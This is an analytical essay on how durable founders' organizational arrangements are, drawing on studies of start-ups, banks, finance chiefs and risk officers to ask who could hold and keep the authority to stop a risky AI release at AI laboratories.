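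In a 2007 article, Burton and Beckman found that the background of the first person to hold a post affected how quickly later holders left. If the first holder had an unusual background for that kind of job, all the successors had high turnover. Successors had the lowest turnover when their background was both normal for the job and similar to the first holder's. Resembling the first holder was linked to lower turnover even when it meant having an unusual background for the job.

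Suppose a company's first head of finance was an engineer. These results suggest the company would replace its heads of finance often. Another engineer would probably last longer than the accountant outsiders would recommend, because the job informally came to fit the engineer who created it.

Applying this to AI safety is again inference, and it is harder because heads of AI safety do not yet have a typical background. Laboratories could reasonably choose a machine-learning researcher, a security engineer or a lawyer. If the profession later settles on one of these, laboratories that began with another may find that their safety chiefs keep leaving. That would matter for the stop right, because somebody six months into the job is poorly placed to defy a chief executive. But a long stay does not prove authority either, since an adviser who never objects may well stay longest.

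### Eight start-ups that kept reorganizing

GitHub, which makes software tools, worked without bosses for its first seven years. In 2015 it introduced several layers of management and standard job titles. The games company Valve has had no managers below its founder for more than two decades. In *Adaptation or Persistence?*, Alexy, Poetz and colleagues (2021) use these two companies to ask when early designs last, then try to answer the question by closely observing eight start-ups.

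The researchers found the eight information technology ventures through business incubators at two European universities. Each had two to four founders, and the largest had about a dozen other people working for it. The researchers held 21 interviews with 15 founders, which produced nearly a thousand pages of transcripts. In the first interviews, they had founders lay out their current organization with colored cards and photographed the result. In later interviews, they showed founders the photographs and asked what had changed, which made it harder for founders to misremember the earlier organization.

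The team recorded how each venture handled five basic problems: dividing the work into tasks, assigning the tasks, rewarding people, sharing information, and managing exceptions. Managing exceptions means settling whatever the normal routine does not, including disputes, and is the closest of the five to safety authority.

The eight ventures started with five arrangements each, and at most three of those forty stayed the same over an average of two to three years. The researchers identified 121 occasions on which a venture received feedback, such as a complaint from an investor or a quarrel between founders. All but two led to a change in at least one arrangement. The way of managing exceptions changed on 49 of the 121 occasions, or two to three times a year per venture. Some of these changes strengthened hierarchy and others moved toward delegation or consensus, so the ventures were not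 all developing in the same direction.

Most changes were small and tended to be closely related to the problem that prompted them. Founders changed how they managed exceptions 71% of the time when people failed to cooperate, compared with 30% of the time when they learned something new about the business opportunity. In 62% of cases they changed no more than two of the five arrangements, although the five depend on one another. If AI companies behave the same way, a dispute over a risky release might lead to a new procedure for disputes that conflicts with the rest of the organization, where bonuses still depend on launching quickly.

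The founders' organizing principles were much more stable. These are their general beliefs about how work and power should be divided, as distinct from the current organization chart. Alexy and colleagues sorted what happened to them into three categories:

| Response to feedback | What the founders did | Occasions (of 121) |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenching | Kept the principle, sometimes in defiance of the feedback | 65 |
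| Extending | Added a principle where they had none, or stretched an old one | 54 |
| Exchanging | Replaced their principles with different ones | 2 |

In one case of entrenching, a founder introduced a project management tool because the team was having trouble coordinating across several locations. The others complained that it was unnecessary, since they believed in organizing themselves and reaching agreement, and the founder dropped the tool.

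Both ventures that replaced their principles had come under severe pressure. One had hired outside programmers on short contracts and nearly failed because they did not finish its main product. Investors had reprimanded the other at length for its lack of structure. Neither went looking for new ideas; in both, someone on the founding team already knew another way of organizing from university or an earlier job, but had never pushed for it.

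Alexy and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how strongly founders hold a principle and how powerful the feedback is. Founders with strong beliefs usually entrench, even when the feedback is harsh. Founders with weaker beliefs usually extend them, and may exchange them if the feedback is both threatening and specific about what to do instead. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on only two cases. If it also holds in AI laboratories, a frightening accident might not be enough to move safety authority where the founders are sure that they should decide. A move would probably be more likely if somebody inside already knew in detail how another industry assigns that authority.

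### Why the chart changes and the principle stays

One of the eight ventures began with no rule for settling disputes, because the two founders' tasks did not overlap. When they wanted to bring in a third founder, they agreed to decide by consensus. As the staff grew, consensus became slow, so the founders used it only among themselves and gave orders to everyone else. The founders never had to accept a decision that one of them opposed, even though an observer comparing organization charts would have recorded two changes in who decides.

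An AI company could likewise replace its safety committee several times in three years, each time with a new name, chair and members, while keeping the principle that its founders have the last word. This is why the Stanford and European findings can both be right. The Stanford researchers started from founders' beliefs and found that those beliefs predicted broad features of management. Alexy and colleagues also found that beliefs were fairly stable, and saw constant change only in specific arrangements.

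In *Founding the Future*, the early posts themselves, and not just beliefs, predicted the later ones, so this explanation does not cover it. The reason there is partly statistical. Suppose one company goes from two specialized senior posts to four in five years, while another goes from four to six. Both have changed their structure, yet the number of posts at the start still predicts which company has more at the end. Finding that early structure predicts later structure therefore doesn't show that the structure stayed the same. Two AI laboratories could both strengthen their safety teams every year, and the one that began with the weaker team could remain behind for a long time without being locked in.

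Principles may also be less stable than they look, because the more abstract a principle is, the more arrangements fit it. The founders of one venture said their main reward was fun, meaning the pleasure of working independently. When grateful customers began writing to them, they decided that this was fun too. Alexy and colleagues count that as extending a principle, but a stricter reader might call it a new principle with the same name. If every extension counted as a change, the founders would have changed their principles on 46% of occasions instead of 2%.

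The same flexibility would make a laboratory's public statements unreliable evidence. "We put safety first" is compatible with almost any holder of the stop right. Founders could give that right to an independent board and say they had always believed in oversight, or take it from a committee and say they had always believed in accountability. The stated principle can therefore stay the same while the right actually changes hands, and a new organization chart can hide continuity.

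Even by the researchers' own categories, the principles were not necessarily stable enough to last for decades. Two of the eight ventures replaced theirs within two to three years. That is about 11% a year, assuming a constant rate, compared with about 65% for the specific arrangements. At 11% a year, only about one set of principles in ten would survive for twenty years. But with only eight ventures, the data are compatible with yearly rates from about 1% to about 34%, so the true rate could be well above or well below the 3.4% threshold for lasting two decades. The study gives good reason to think that principles outlast specific arrangements, but it doesn't show whether they last for decades.

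### Survivors, memories and short records

The Stanford sample included only companies that were operating and had ten employees in 1994 or 1995, which probably makes founding models look more durable than they are. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reported that companies in the project were three times more likely to fail if they had altered the founder's model. If half of all start-ups changed their model, and 30% of those failed compared with 10% of the rest, then 56% of the survivors available to later researchers would have kept their model, although only half of the original companies did. The distortion is modest here, but it grows as failures accumulate.

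A larger worry is that the Stanford founders described their original plans from memory, up to ten years later, when they knew how the company had turned out. If they unknowingly described the company they had ended up with, their accounts would match its present structure whether or not the plans had any influence. The European study shows founders doing this. After one of the two ventures had replaced its principles, its founders said that they had "always planned to do" it that way and had lacked the time, but the researchers' records from before the change did not support this.

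Two features of the Stanford project reduce this problem but do not remove it. Founders answered open questions and the researchers devised the categories afterwards, so founders could not simply choose the label that fitted the present. The researchers also compared the founders' accounts with those of current chief executives. If the results came only from people describing the present, the chief executives' accounts should have matched the present structure at least as well as the founders' did, but they matched it less well. The return visits provide stronger evidence, because a change that takes place after the interview cannot have influenced what the founder said in it.

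The studies are also less independent of one another than they look. Burton co-wrote the Stanford papers and both papers with Beckman. Alexy and colleagues offer a separate check, but many of the founders they studied had based their ideas about organization on what they believed was best practice in Silicon Valley.

The Stanford project followed its companies for only about a decade, and Alexy and colleagues followed theirs for only two to three years. Many founders were still present, which makes it hard to tell a lasting imprint from a founder who is still insisting on the same thing. The same problem applies to Valve, whose founder still runs it. A founder's departure does not necessarily make change easier, since *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* reports that start-ups become less likely to change afterwards.

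Boeker (2019), a curriculum vitae, lists a 1989 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly* on the development of "subunit power", meaning the power of departments or other parts of an organization, in the semiconductor industry from 1958 to 1985. This article is the closest match to the question of whether a first allocation of power lasts, because it studies power rather than the number of managers or the list of senior posts. During those 27 years the industry moved from individual transistors to microprocessors, so companies' surroundings changed enough to test imprinting. The period is therefore well suited to testing entrenchment against the theory that power follows the most pressing problem.

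None of these studies measured safety authority. A company can have twice as many managers as its rivals and still have nobody who can stop a launch. Even the management of exceptions, the nearest equivalent, meant something different in teams of two to four founders, where overruling somebody often meant outvoting a friend. A better study would borrow the method of the photographed cards by asking the founders of many new AI companies who could stop a release, keeping their answers, and returning after each serious dispute to see who had won. It would also have to track the companies that failed.

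## Studies of attempted change: what it costs and who can bring it about

Many companies abandon the model their founders chose. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared the founders' models with those of current chief executives at 156 companies from the Stanford project. At 75 of them, the two differed on at least one of the project's three points, which were how to keep employees, how to choose them and how to control their work. The typical company was about six years old, so the founding model changed at roughly 10% a year. This rate is close to the 11% implied by the eight European start-ups, and too high for most founding models to last two decades.

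The true rate could be higher, given the sample's bias toward survivors, or lower, because two people may describe the same arrangement differently.

### Staff who leave when the model changes

In *Labor Pains*, Baron and colleagues examined staff turnover at 101 of the Stanford companies between 1991 and 1995. On average, 13% of employees left each year. The simplest version of their analysis relates the square root of the turnover rate *T*, in percent, to the number of points *n* on which the model had changed:

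√*T* = 2.594 + 0.660*n*

This gives a turnover rate of about 7% a year for a company that kept its founder's model, 11% if one point had changed, 15% for two and 21% for all three. (The article gives the difference between no changes and three as 3.92 percentage points, but that comes from squaring 3 × 0.660 without first adding the constant.) The effect hardly shrank when the researchers controlled for company age, size, industry and funding. After four years, 76% of an original group of employees would still be there at 7% annual turnover, compared with 39% at 21%.

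Long-serving employees seem to have been the most likely to leave. For each point that had changed, the proportion of staff with at least five years' service was about five percentage points lower, even among companies with similar recent turnover. Losing these people may also do the most harm. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2021) found that losing an early employee makes a start-up smaller for at least ten years, whereas losing a later one does only brief damage.

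Companies with higher turnover also grew more slowly. Based on the 54 companies with complete data, a company otherwise expected to have $16 million in revenue two years later would be expected to have about $13 million if its turnover were ten percentage points higher.

The kind of change matters too. Giving a committee with written criteria the right to order a stop would move a laboratory toward the bureaucratic model, and Silicon Valley employees generally disliked such moves. The one company that changed from the star model to bureaucracy had especially high turnover. A laboratory where senior researchers settle their own safety questions resembles the star model, so it might lose some of those researchers if it created such a committee. One company is very little evidence, although Baron and colleagues had predicted this result.

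Staff losses could be smaller for two reasons. Moving the stop right changes how a company controls work but need not change how it chooses or keeps employees, so a rise from 7% to 11% is a better guide than a rise to 21%. The direction of the move may also matter. The researchers think that changing the model drives people out because it breaks the understanding on which they joined. If a laboratory recruited people by promising caution, it could lose more staff by weakening its safety authority than by strengthening it.

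It's also uncertain how much of the turnover the changes caused. The researchers did not know exactly when each model changed, so some companies may have changed theirs because people were already leaving. But nobody mentioned this in the interviews, and the effect persisted after the researchers allowed for layoffs, financial and legal trouble, and executive departures.

### Failure, stock market listing and market value

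Hannan and colleagues followed the companies until June 2001. Of the 154 they could analyze for survival, 28 failed, meaning they closed, disappeared or sold themselves in circumstances that commentators described as failure. The table compares companies that changed their founding model, hired a chief executive from outside, or did both, with companies that did neither. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

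| Outcome | Changed the model only | Hired an outside chief executive only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of failure | 3.3 times as high | 0.9 times as high* | 3.1 times as high |
| Rate of stock market listing | 0.6 times as high* | 1.6 times as high* | 1.4 times as high* |
| Monthly growth in market value after listing | 5% lower | 1% lower* | 3% lower |

The researchers also looked for particular changes of model that improved a company's prospects. They found no robust benefit, except that abandoning the star model seemed to help companies go public.

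Hannan and colleagues calculated that, with a 5% monthly difference in growth, a company with a stable model would after three years be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical one that had changed. The calculation ignores their estimate that larger companies grew slightly more slowly, which would reduce the ratio to about 3.6. Even that seems too large to take literally, since it comes from 42 companies during a stock market bubble and the crash that followed.

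In this study the changes of model came before the outcomes, so the order of events is clearer than in the turnover study. But a company already in trouble might change its model in desperation and then fail anyway. The researchers reply that companies with changed models were worth about as much as the others on their first day of trading, so investors did not see them as weaker. This is a reasonable answer for companies that went public, but the failure figures also include companies that never did, and those in the worst trouble were probably among them.

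### Replacing the chief executive

A new chief executive seems to be less disruptive than a new model. In the turnover study, more employees left when the chief executive changed, but most of this effect disappeared once Baron and colleagues controlled for changes in the model. Appointing an outside chief executive who kept the founder's model had no clear effect on failure or growth. The abstract of the 2006 article attributes slower growth in market value to outside appointments, but the detailed results show a clear slowdown only where the model also changed. Employees may therefore care more about what a new leader changes than about the appointment itself.

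This comparison is weaker than it looks because only 18 companies hired an outsider and kept their model. Their results are compatible with a failure rate from about one sixth to about five times that of companies that neither hired an outsider nor changed their model, so hiring an outsider could be as dangerous as changing the model.

Losing a founder can drive employees away. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026) uses US Census records to study start-ups whose founders died prematurely. Staff turnover rose significantly after the deaths, especially in older and larger start-ups and among employees who had worked with the founder for a long time.

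Planned replacement seems to go better. Ewens and Marx, in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found that start-ups performed worse after venture capitalists replaced a founder, but suspected that investors were replacing founders at companies already in difficulty. To account for this, they used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from joining rivals. These changes affected the supply of outside executives regardless of how a particular start-up was doing. In this analysis, replacing founders improved performance. Rice University's *Changing CEO before IPO may raise valuation* (2020) describes a study of 1,156 listings, which found that changing the chief executive before going public could also raise a company's value.

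But a company's performance can improve without a change in who holds power. A new chief executive can raise the company's value while keeping all the decision rights the founder had.

### When a founder dies

Founders may be one reason a company fails to change. They chose the original arrangement, may be attached to it, and often have the power to protect it. The Stanford data fit this explanation. Baron and colleagues report that 64% of companies where a founder was still chief executive had kept the founding model on all three points, compared with 24% of the others.

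But investors often remove founders because they want the company to change direction, so change after a founder leaves may be due to the investors. Also, in the Stanford comparison, where the founder was still in charge, the same person may have described both the original model and the current one, which would make the two look more alike.

In *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim used premature deaths to separate the effects of a founder's absence from the reasons for it. Their data came from US administrative records covering about 33,000 start-ups from 1990 to 2015. They compared start-ups that had suddenly lost a founder with very similar ones in the same region and industry that had not. They counted a start-up as changed if it moved to a different industry or location.

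Start-ups became less likely to change after a founder died, but accounts differ on how much less likely. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of J. Daniel Kim's business school, reports about 50%, while Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* reports about 24%. If 20 of every 100 start-ups would otherwise have changed, 10 would still change under the first figure and about 15 under the second. The effect was stronger in recessions, and the researchers found no meaningful effect from losing people who were not founders.

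Kim and Kim conclude that founders usually make change easier because they can bring together the people and money it needs. On this view, removing a founder who resists a new safety arrangement might leave nobody able to introduce one.

Another explanation is that the death weakens the company. Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* describes a study of 1,500 entrepreneurs in which Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide found that small start-ups often did not survive a founder's death and that sales at larger ones fell by 60% on average. A company that has lost most of its sales may be unable to afford a move, whoever is in charge. If so, evidence from founders' deaths would still show that change takes resources, but not that it takes a founder's authority.

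Failing to change may harm an organization considerably. According to MIT News, start-ups that changed their line of business tended to perform better, especially around recessions, though successful start-ups may simply find it easier to enter a new business. The Stanford companies that changed their employment model did worse, so the effect of change probably depends on what a company changes.

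### Why a new line of business differs from a new holder of the stop right

A start-up can change industries without anyone inside it losing power. The founder can order the move, keep control and benefit if it succeeds. A founder who holds the stop right, however, gives up some control by transferring it. The ability to mobilize people and money helps with both kinds of change, but a founder has much less reason to use it to transfer the stop right.

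Losing a founder with long experience in the start-up's industry reduced the chance of change by less than losing other founders did. Kim and Kim infer that such experienced founders sometimes reinforce the status quo. Their example is Tim Westergren, a founder of the online radio company Pandora, who refused for years to abandon curated radio while Spotify was winning over listeners with music on demand. Founders of AI laboratories who spent their careers in AI research may be more like these experienced founders than like the average founder.

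Size also limits the comparison. J. Daniel Kim told Knowledge at Wharton that in established organizations, unlike start-ups, a change of leader often brings renewal. The leading AI companies are young but far larger than an ordinary start-up, so it is unclear which pattern they would follow.

### Phone makers that reorganized every four years

Large companies reorganize often, even without a new leader. *Seeds of change* (Raveendran, 2020) used press articles, annual reports and other records to identify 102 reorganizations of top-level units at 34 cell phone manufacturers from 1983 to 2008. That is about one every four years per company. If safety authority moved that often, almost no initial assignment of it would last two decades.

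But these reorganizations did not necessarily move authority. Raveendran distinguishes between where decisions are made and how a company groups its employees, and measures only the grouping. A company can group people by function, with all its engineers in one unit, or by product or market, with engineers and salespeople together. Each arrangement solves some problems and neglects others. Once employees have adjusted to an arrangement, the problems it neglects become more noticeable, and managers reorganize to deal with them.

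The phone makers behaved much as this theory predicts. Companies with more functional units tended to move toward product and market units, and vice versa. A rise of ten percentage points in the proportion of functional units was associated with about 16% less time until the next reorganization. Raveendran's explanation is that people from similar backgrounds learn to work together faster, so the limits of the arrangement show up earlier.

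The back-and-forth pattern could also be a statistical effect. If companies chose each structure at random, they would usually follow an extreme one with one closer to the average. Raveendran acknowledges that the sample is too small to rule this out, but argues that random choice would not explain the difference in timing.

An AI company faces a similar choice between a central safety team and safety staff spread among its product groups. A central team can build expertise but may lose touch with products, while scattered staff know the products but may find it harder to act together. If the company behaves like the phone makers, it will alternate between the two. It might then break up a central safety team and later rebuild it, and the same executive could hold the stop right throughout.

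All the reorganizations in the sample recombined existing units. A new product line or market usually developed lower in the company before it got a place at the top. By analogy, safety staff might get a top-level unit sooner if they already had a working group elsewhere in the company, though this would not by itself give them a stop right.

### Conditions for moving safety authority

These studies support three conditions under which an organization could move safety authority to a new holder. The grades in the table rate the evidence on organizational change in general, because none of the studies measured safety authority.

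| Condition | Grade | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader can mobilize people and money | Moderate | Start-ups changed less after a founder's sudden death | The changes were of industry or location, and the death may have weakened the company |
| Insiders already know an alternative | Weak | Both European start-ups that replaced their principles used ideas a founder already had | Two cases, with no count of companies that knew an alternative and ignored it |
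| The company can tolerate the disruption | Moderate | Turnover and failure were higher after a change of founding model | Uncertain cause, and a much broader change than moving a stop right |

Even a well-funded laboratory may not be able to tolerate the disruption. The Stanford companies competed for scarce engineers who could easily find other jobs, and leading AI researchers are in a similar position today. A laboratory could afford to replace a hundred ordinary employees and still be badly hurt if a dozen senior researchers left together.

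The leader must also want the change. The table leaves this out because none of these studies measured it. Replacing an unwilling founder could fail if the successor has less influence over staff and investors. Conditions are most favorable when a founder decides to give up the right while still in charge and can persuade the senior researchers to stay.

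## Decades of data on who holds power and controls risk in established firms

Records of large US companies' share prices, accounts and senior executives cover much longer periods than any study of start-ups. These records seem to conflict. Banks that did badly in one financial crisis tended to do badly in another nine years later, even under a new chief executive. Yet the department from which the largest companies drew their leaders changed twice between 1919 and 1979, and a finance post that none of them had in the early 1960s was the second-highest position in most of them by 2000.

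### Banks founded under different branching rules

Before 1978, US banks could do business only in their home state, and only some states let them open branches. Deregulation then allowed banks to buy others across state lines, according to a Hong Kong university's summary of research by Christopher Marquis and Zhi Huang (HKUST, 2011). Banks that had started under different rules now had the same opportunity to buy banks in other states.

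Marquis and Huang argue in *Acquisitions as exaptation* (2010) that conditions at a bank's founding affected how it used this opportunity. State branching policy, modernization and political culture influenced whether a bank learned to manage scattered branches, a skill that later helped it absorb other banks. Biologists call this kind of reuse exaptation.

*The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, an earlier version of the research by Marquis, controlled for present-day conditions. Banks were still more likely to acquire other firms if their home state had permitted branching when they were founded, or if they were founded in a richer state. The strength of the branching effect varied with the state's wealth, urbanization and technical infrastructure.

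This is a good test of imprinting because the difference between the banks remained after the rules changed. But a bank founded in a branching state in 1920 could have had more than fifty years of practice at running branches by 1978, so its skill may come more from practice than from its founding. Data on banks founded before their states changed their branching rules would help separate the two.

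A skill can also last without giving the people who have it authority. An AI laboratory that began by reviewing its research papers before publication might later find the same routine useful for reviewing dangerous models, but the reviewers might still be unable to stop a release.

### The same banks in two crises

In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors around the world sold risky assets. A typical US bank's shares lost about a quarter of their value within two months. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) asked whether the banks that suffered most had learned from the experience by the 2007–2008 crisis.

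The study covered 347 US banks that existed in both 1998 and 2006. For the 1998 crisis, it measured each bank's share return from 3 August to the share's lowest price that year. For the later crisis, it used the annualized return from July 2007 to December 2008, which averaged −31%. The banks hit hardest in 1998 did worse than others in the later crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned to be careful. Each percentage point that a bank had lost in 1998 predicted an additional annualized loss of about 0.66 points in the later crisis.

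| Comparison | Result in the later crisis |
|---|---|
| 1998 return one standard deviation (12.5 points) lower | Annualized return 8.2 points lower, or 6.1 after controls |
| Worst fifth of banks in 1998, compared with the best fifth | Annualized return almost 23 points lower, or 17 after controls |
| 1998 return one standard deviation lower, after controls | Probability of failure 5 points higher, against an average of 7.5% |

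The controls included each bank's size, recent returns and leverage, which is roughly the ratio of its assets to its owners' stake. Leverage one standard deviation higher predicted a return 7 points lower, so a bank's performance nine years earlier predicted its return about as well as its leverage just before the crisis did.

The persistence was far from complete. A bank that performed one standard deviation below average in 1998 still had about a seven-in-eight chance of surviving. The pattern came mainly from the worst-performing fifth of banks, since the other four fifths did not differ clearly from one another.

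Fahlenbrach and colleagues considered whether individual leaders explained why banks performed similarly in both crises. The same chief executive was in office in 1998 and 2006 at 43% of the banks, but performance in the earlier crisis predicted performance in the later one about equally well at banks that had changed leaders. Their test might have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that a bank's exposure to crises can persist after its chief executive leaves. This is often impossible to test in start-ups because the founder is still there.

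Bank size mattered more. Among the smaller half of the banks, those with less than about $2 billion in assets, performance in 1998 did not predict performance in the later crisis. The smaller banks had lost just as much in 1998 as the larger ones, so a milder first crisis does not explain the difference. Large banks may be harder to change, as theories of structural inertia predict, or they may have expected the government to rescue them. But the effect was no stronger among banks with more than $50 billion in assets, which had the most reason to expect a rescue.

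Some bankers did claim to have learned from 1998. Lehman Brothers' chief executive said in March 2008, "We learned a ton in '98", six months before the firm went bankrupt. After 1998, an executive at Goldman Sachs wanted to reduce the firm's dependence on short-term borrowing, and got permission to lengthen its funding in 2004. A senior executive at Credit Suisse attributed the bank's relatively good performance in 2008 to lessons from 1998, but the bank collapsed in 2023.

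The banks that did badly in both crises had relied more on short-term funding and grown faster beforehand. Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012), describing the published version of the study, attributes the pattern to persistence in a bank's risk culture, its business model or both. The data cannot separate these two explanations, and they go back only a few years before the 1998 crisis, so they do not show when the habits formed. Shareholders could have earned more from these habits in good years than they expected to lose in bad ones, so for them the persistence need not be lock-in, though depositors and taxpayers would probably judge it differently.

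### From the factory to the finance office

In a 1987 article, the sociologist Neil Fligstein examined the careers of the presidents of the hundred largest non-financial US companies at ten-year intervals from 1919 to 1979. Early in the period, most presidents were entrepreneurs or had risen through manufacturing. Presidents from sales and marketing became dominant in the middle decades, followed by presidents from finance.

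Two changes in sixty years is one every thirty years, which is close to the minimum rate needed for half of all first allocations to move within two decades. The thirty-year average is for the group as a whole, so a single company could have changed more often or never.

*The Transformation of Corporate Control* (Fligstein, 1993) attributes the changes to law, strategy and imitation, and gives the state a particularly large role. The clearest example is the Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950, which restricted purchases of competitors, suppliers and customers. Companies that wanted to grow by acquisition therefore had to buy businesses in unrelated industries. No head of manufacturing or sales understood all of these businesses, but finance executives could compare them by their rates of return. They told boards that diversification was the future and that they were the best people to manage it.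 By 1980, fewer than a quarter of the 500 largest industrial companies made all their sales within one broad industry.

The act gave accountants more power by changing which problem was most pressing, as theories of departmental power predict, though Congress had not intended this effect.

In the multidivisional form, each product or market has its own division. Fligstein (2000), in *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979*, found that companies adopted this structure in three circumstances: when their strategy was to sell several products, when their president came from sales or finance, and when other firms in their industry had changed their structure. The second result suggests that power and structure reinforce each other, because presidents are more likely to choose a structure that suits their background.

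Knafo and Dutta (2019), in *The Myth of the Shareholder Revolution and the Financialization of the Firm*, dispute part of this account. They argue that Fligstein conflates ordinary diversified companies with the conglomerates of the 1960s, a small group of outsiders. Both used financial accounts to compare their divisions, but only the conglomerates systematically issued shares and bonds to pay for takeovers, which made them a threat to established companies. On this view, the turn to finance spread through conflict between companies as well as through imitation, and the later pressure from shareholders was largely a consequence of that turn.

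If Knafo and Dutta are right, established companies may ignore a new way of organizing until a rival uses it against them. Safety authority would then be less likely to spread, because a company with a strong stop right does not usually threaten to take over its competitors.

Finance soon lost its lead as a background for chief executives. Ocasio and Kim (1995), in *The circulation of managerial elites*, documented a decline in chief executives from finance at large US manufacturers between 1981 and 1992. Kecht, Lizzeri and Saidi (2026), in *Aging at the Very Top*, found that companies are appointing older chief executives with longer and more varied careers, which they attribute to rising demand for generalists. According to Strategic Finance's *From CFO to CEO*, high-growth firms are less likely than mature, steadily growing firms to have a former finance chief as chief executive.

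### How the chief financial officer rose

While fewer chief executives came from finance, the finance department gained power through a new position, the chief financial officer. Zorn (2003), in *Le triomphe du directeur financier*, used an annual directory of executives to follow 429 large listed US companies from 1963 to 2000. Zorn drew the sample from every year's list of the largest firms so that it would include firms that later disappeared. No company in the sample had a chief financial officer before the late 1960s. A decade later, 8% had one, and by 2000 more than 80% did.

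The post spread in three stages. A few highly diversified companies adopted it first, including Olin, which made chemicals and aluminum and also published books. Most other companies still had a treasurer who kept the accounts and prepared tax returns.

The second stage began with new accounting rules. Inflation was high in the 1970s, and regulators wanted companies to report what it would cost to replace their inventory and equipment. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, required this of about a thousand large companies from 1976, and the accounting profession's standard-setters extended the requirement in 1979. One early study estimated that the new method would reduce pre-tax profits by 19% on average, though the research as a whole was inconclusive. The business press exaggerated the threat and presented the chief financial officer as the person to deal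 with it.

In the third stage, from the mid-1980s, executives' pay depended more on share prices, and stock analysts examined companies more closely. The chief financial officer became responsible for managing investors' expectations. The chief operating officer, often the presumed heir to the chief executive, became less common, and by 2000 only about one company in three had one. Investors associated the post with diversification, which had gone out of fashion. Safety posts could become less common in the same way if investors came to see them as a sign of an outdated strategy.

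The decline of the operating chief and the wider duties of the finance chief suggest that the change went beyond titles, but counting titles does not prove that power moved. Some companies may only have given their treasurer a grander title, and top teams were also growing. At about 300 large US companies, the number of executives reporting to the chief executive doubled from five to ten between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, and three quarters of the additional posts went to heads of functions such as finance, marketing and personnel.

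The finance chief's purpose changed as well. In 1999, a magazine for finance chiefs gave an award to Enron's Andrew Fastow, who was later arrested over the accounting fraud that ruined the company. Fastow had the skill and rank to stop misleading accounts, but he worked to produce them. Zorn argues that such frauds came from a model of management that put the share price first, as well as from personal greed. A safety chief at an AI company would face a similar conflict if their bonus depended on successful launches.

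After these scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones. Arthur Levitt, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told an audience of finance executives in 2003 that they were the people who say no. The certification requirement gives them some power to do so, because a finance chief who refuses to sign can cause serious trouble for the company. But the finance chief does not have a full stop right, since the chief executive could try to find a more willing replacement.

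### Risk officers with and without power

Banks have also created chief risk officers, whose job is closer to having authority over safety. Fahlenbrach and colleagues mention a study by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, which found that US bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks) with strong and independent risk management tended to take less risk. The published version, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), covers 1995 to 2010.

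Ellul and Yerramilli scored banks on whether they had a risk officer and whether that officer was a senior executive, was among the five best-paid people and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. The score also reflected whether the board's risk committee was experienced and active. Banks that scored higher before the 2007 crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses and better returns.

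Pay is an imperfect but sensible measure of a risk officer's power. It is harder to show that this power reduces risk. If banks keep the same risk culture for a decade, a cautious bank might pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans without the officer having stopped anything. The index also does not record who could refuse a transaction.

After the crisis, Congress made part of this structure mandatory. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to require a risk committee on the boards of publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets. In 2014, the Federal Reserve also required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the risk committee and the chief executive. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold for the committees to $50 billion, so smaller banks could drop theirs after only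 a few years.

The rules gave directors more access to evidence, because a risk officer who reports to the board can tell them what the chief executive might prefer to leave out. But the rules do not require firms to let the officer veto a loan or a trade, so they did not by themselves change who had the right to stop one.

Firms can also leave a legally required post vacant. Silicon Valley Bank, which had more than $200 billion in assets, had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022. It failed in March 2023 after losses on bonds and a run by depositors. The legal requirement was not enough to make the bank treat filling the post as urgent. However, the bank had made its risky investments before the post became vacant, and one case cannot show how the mandate worked in general.

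Ellul and Yerramilli's findings also do not show whether the mandate worked, because they come almost entirely from years when banks could choose how high to rank their risk officers. A bank that willingly creates a powerful post may behave quite differently from one that creates it to satisfy an examiner.

Field studies inside banks help to explain the difference. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) draws on detailed case studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others between 2001 and 2010. Some risk departments concentrated on measuring risk as precisely as possible, while others distrusted risk models and gave top managers scenarios and expert opinions about emerging dangers. Risk officers in similar posts therefore did substantially different jobs.

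Matthew Hall, Mikes and Yuval Millo followed risk managers at two UK banks for five years in *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (2015). They found that influence depended only partly on formal position. Risk managers also had to build personal connections with decision-makers and develop tools, such as reports and forecasts, that competed successfully for managers' attention. A law can create a post quickly, but this influence takes years to build, and some of it may disappear when the person leaves.

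### Whether security chiefs still report to technology chiefs

Heads of information security have a similar problem. They may need to delay a system that the head of technology wants to launch, and in many organizations the head of technology is their boss.

US official rules differ on who security officers should report to. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required each federal agency's chief information officer to designate a senior security officer, and the law that updated it in 2014 kept this arrangement. Federal law has therefore placed agency security officers under the technology chief for more than twenty years. By contrast, bank regulators' 2016 handbook for examiners advises that security officers should not report to the managers of information technology operations.

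There is no good long-term data on whom security chiefs report to across companies in general. Recruiters and security vendors publish surveys, but the companies that answer differ from year to year, so the percentages can change even if no company changes its reporting line. Since late 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to describe in their annual reports management's role in handling cybersecurity risk. These filings are a better source because they are compulsory, but they cover only about three years, and companies need not disclose whom the security chief reports to.

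### Laws that create problems and laws that create posts

The laws in these cases affected power in different ways.

| Law or rule | What it required | What happened to power |
|---|---|---|
| Celler-Kefauver Act, 1950 | Limits on buying related businesses | Finance executives gained, though the act gave them no role |
| Inflation accounting rules, 1976–1979 | New figures in company reports | Finance chiefs gained, though the rules did not require the post |
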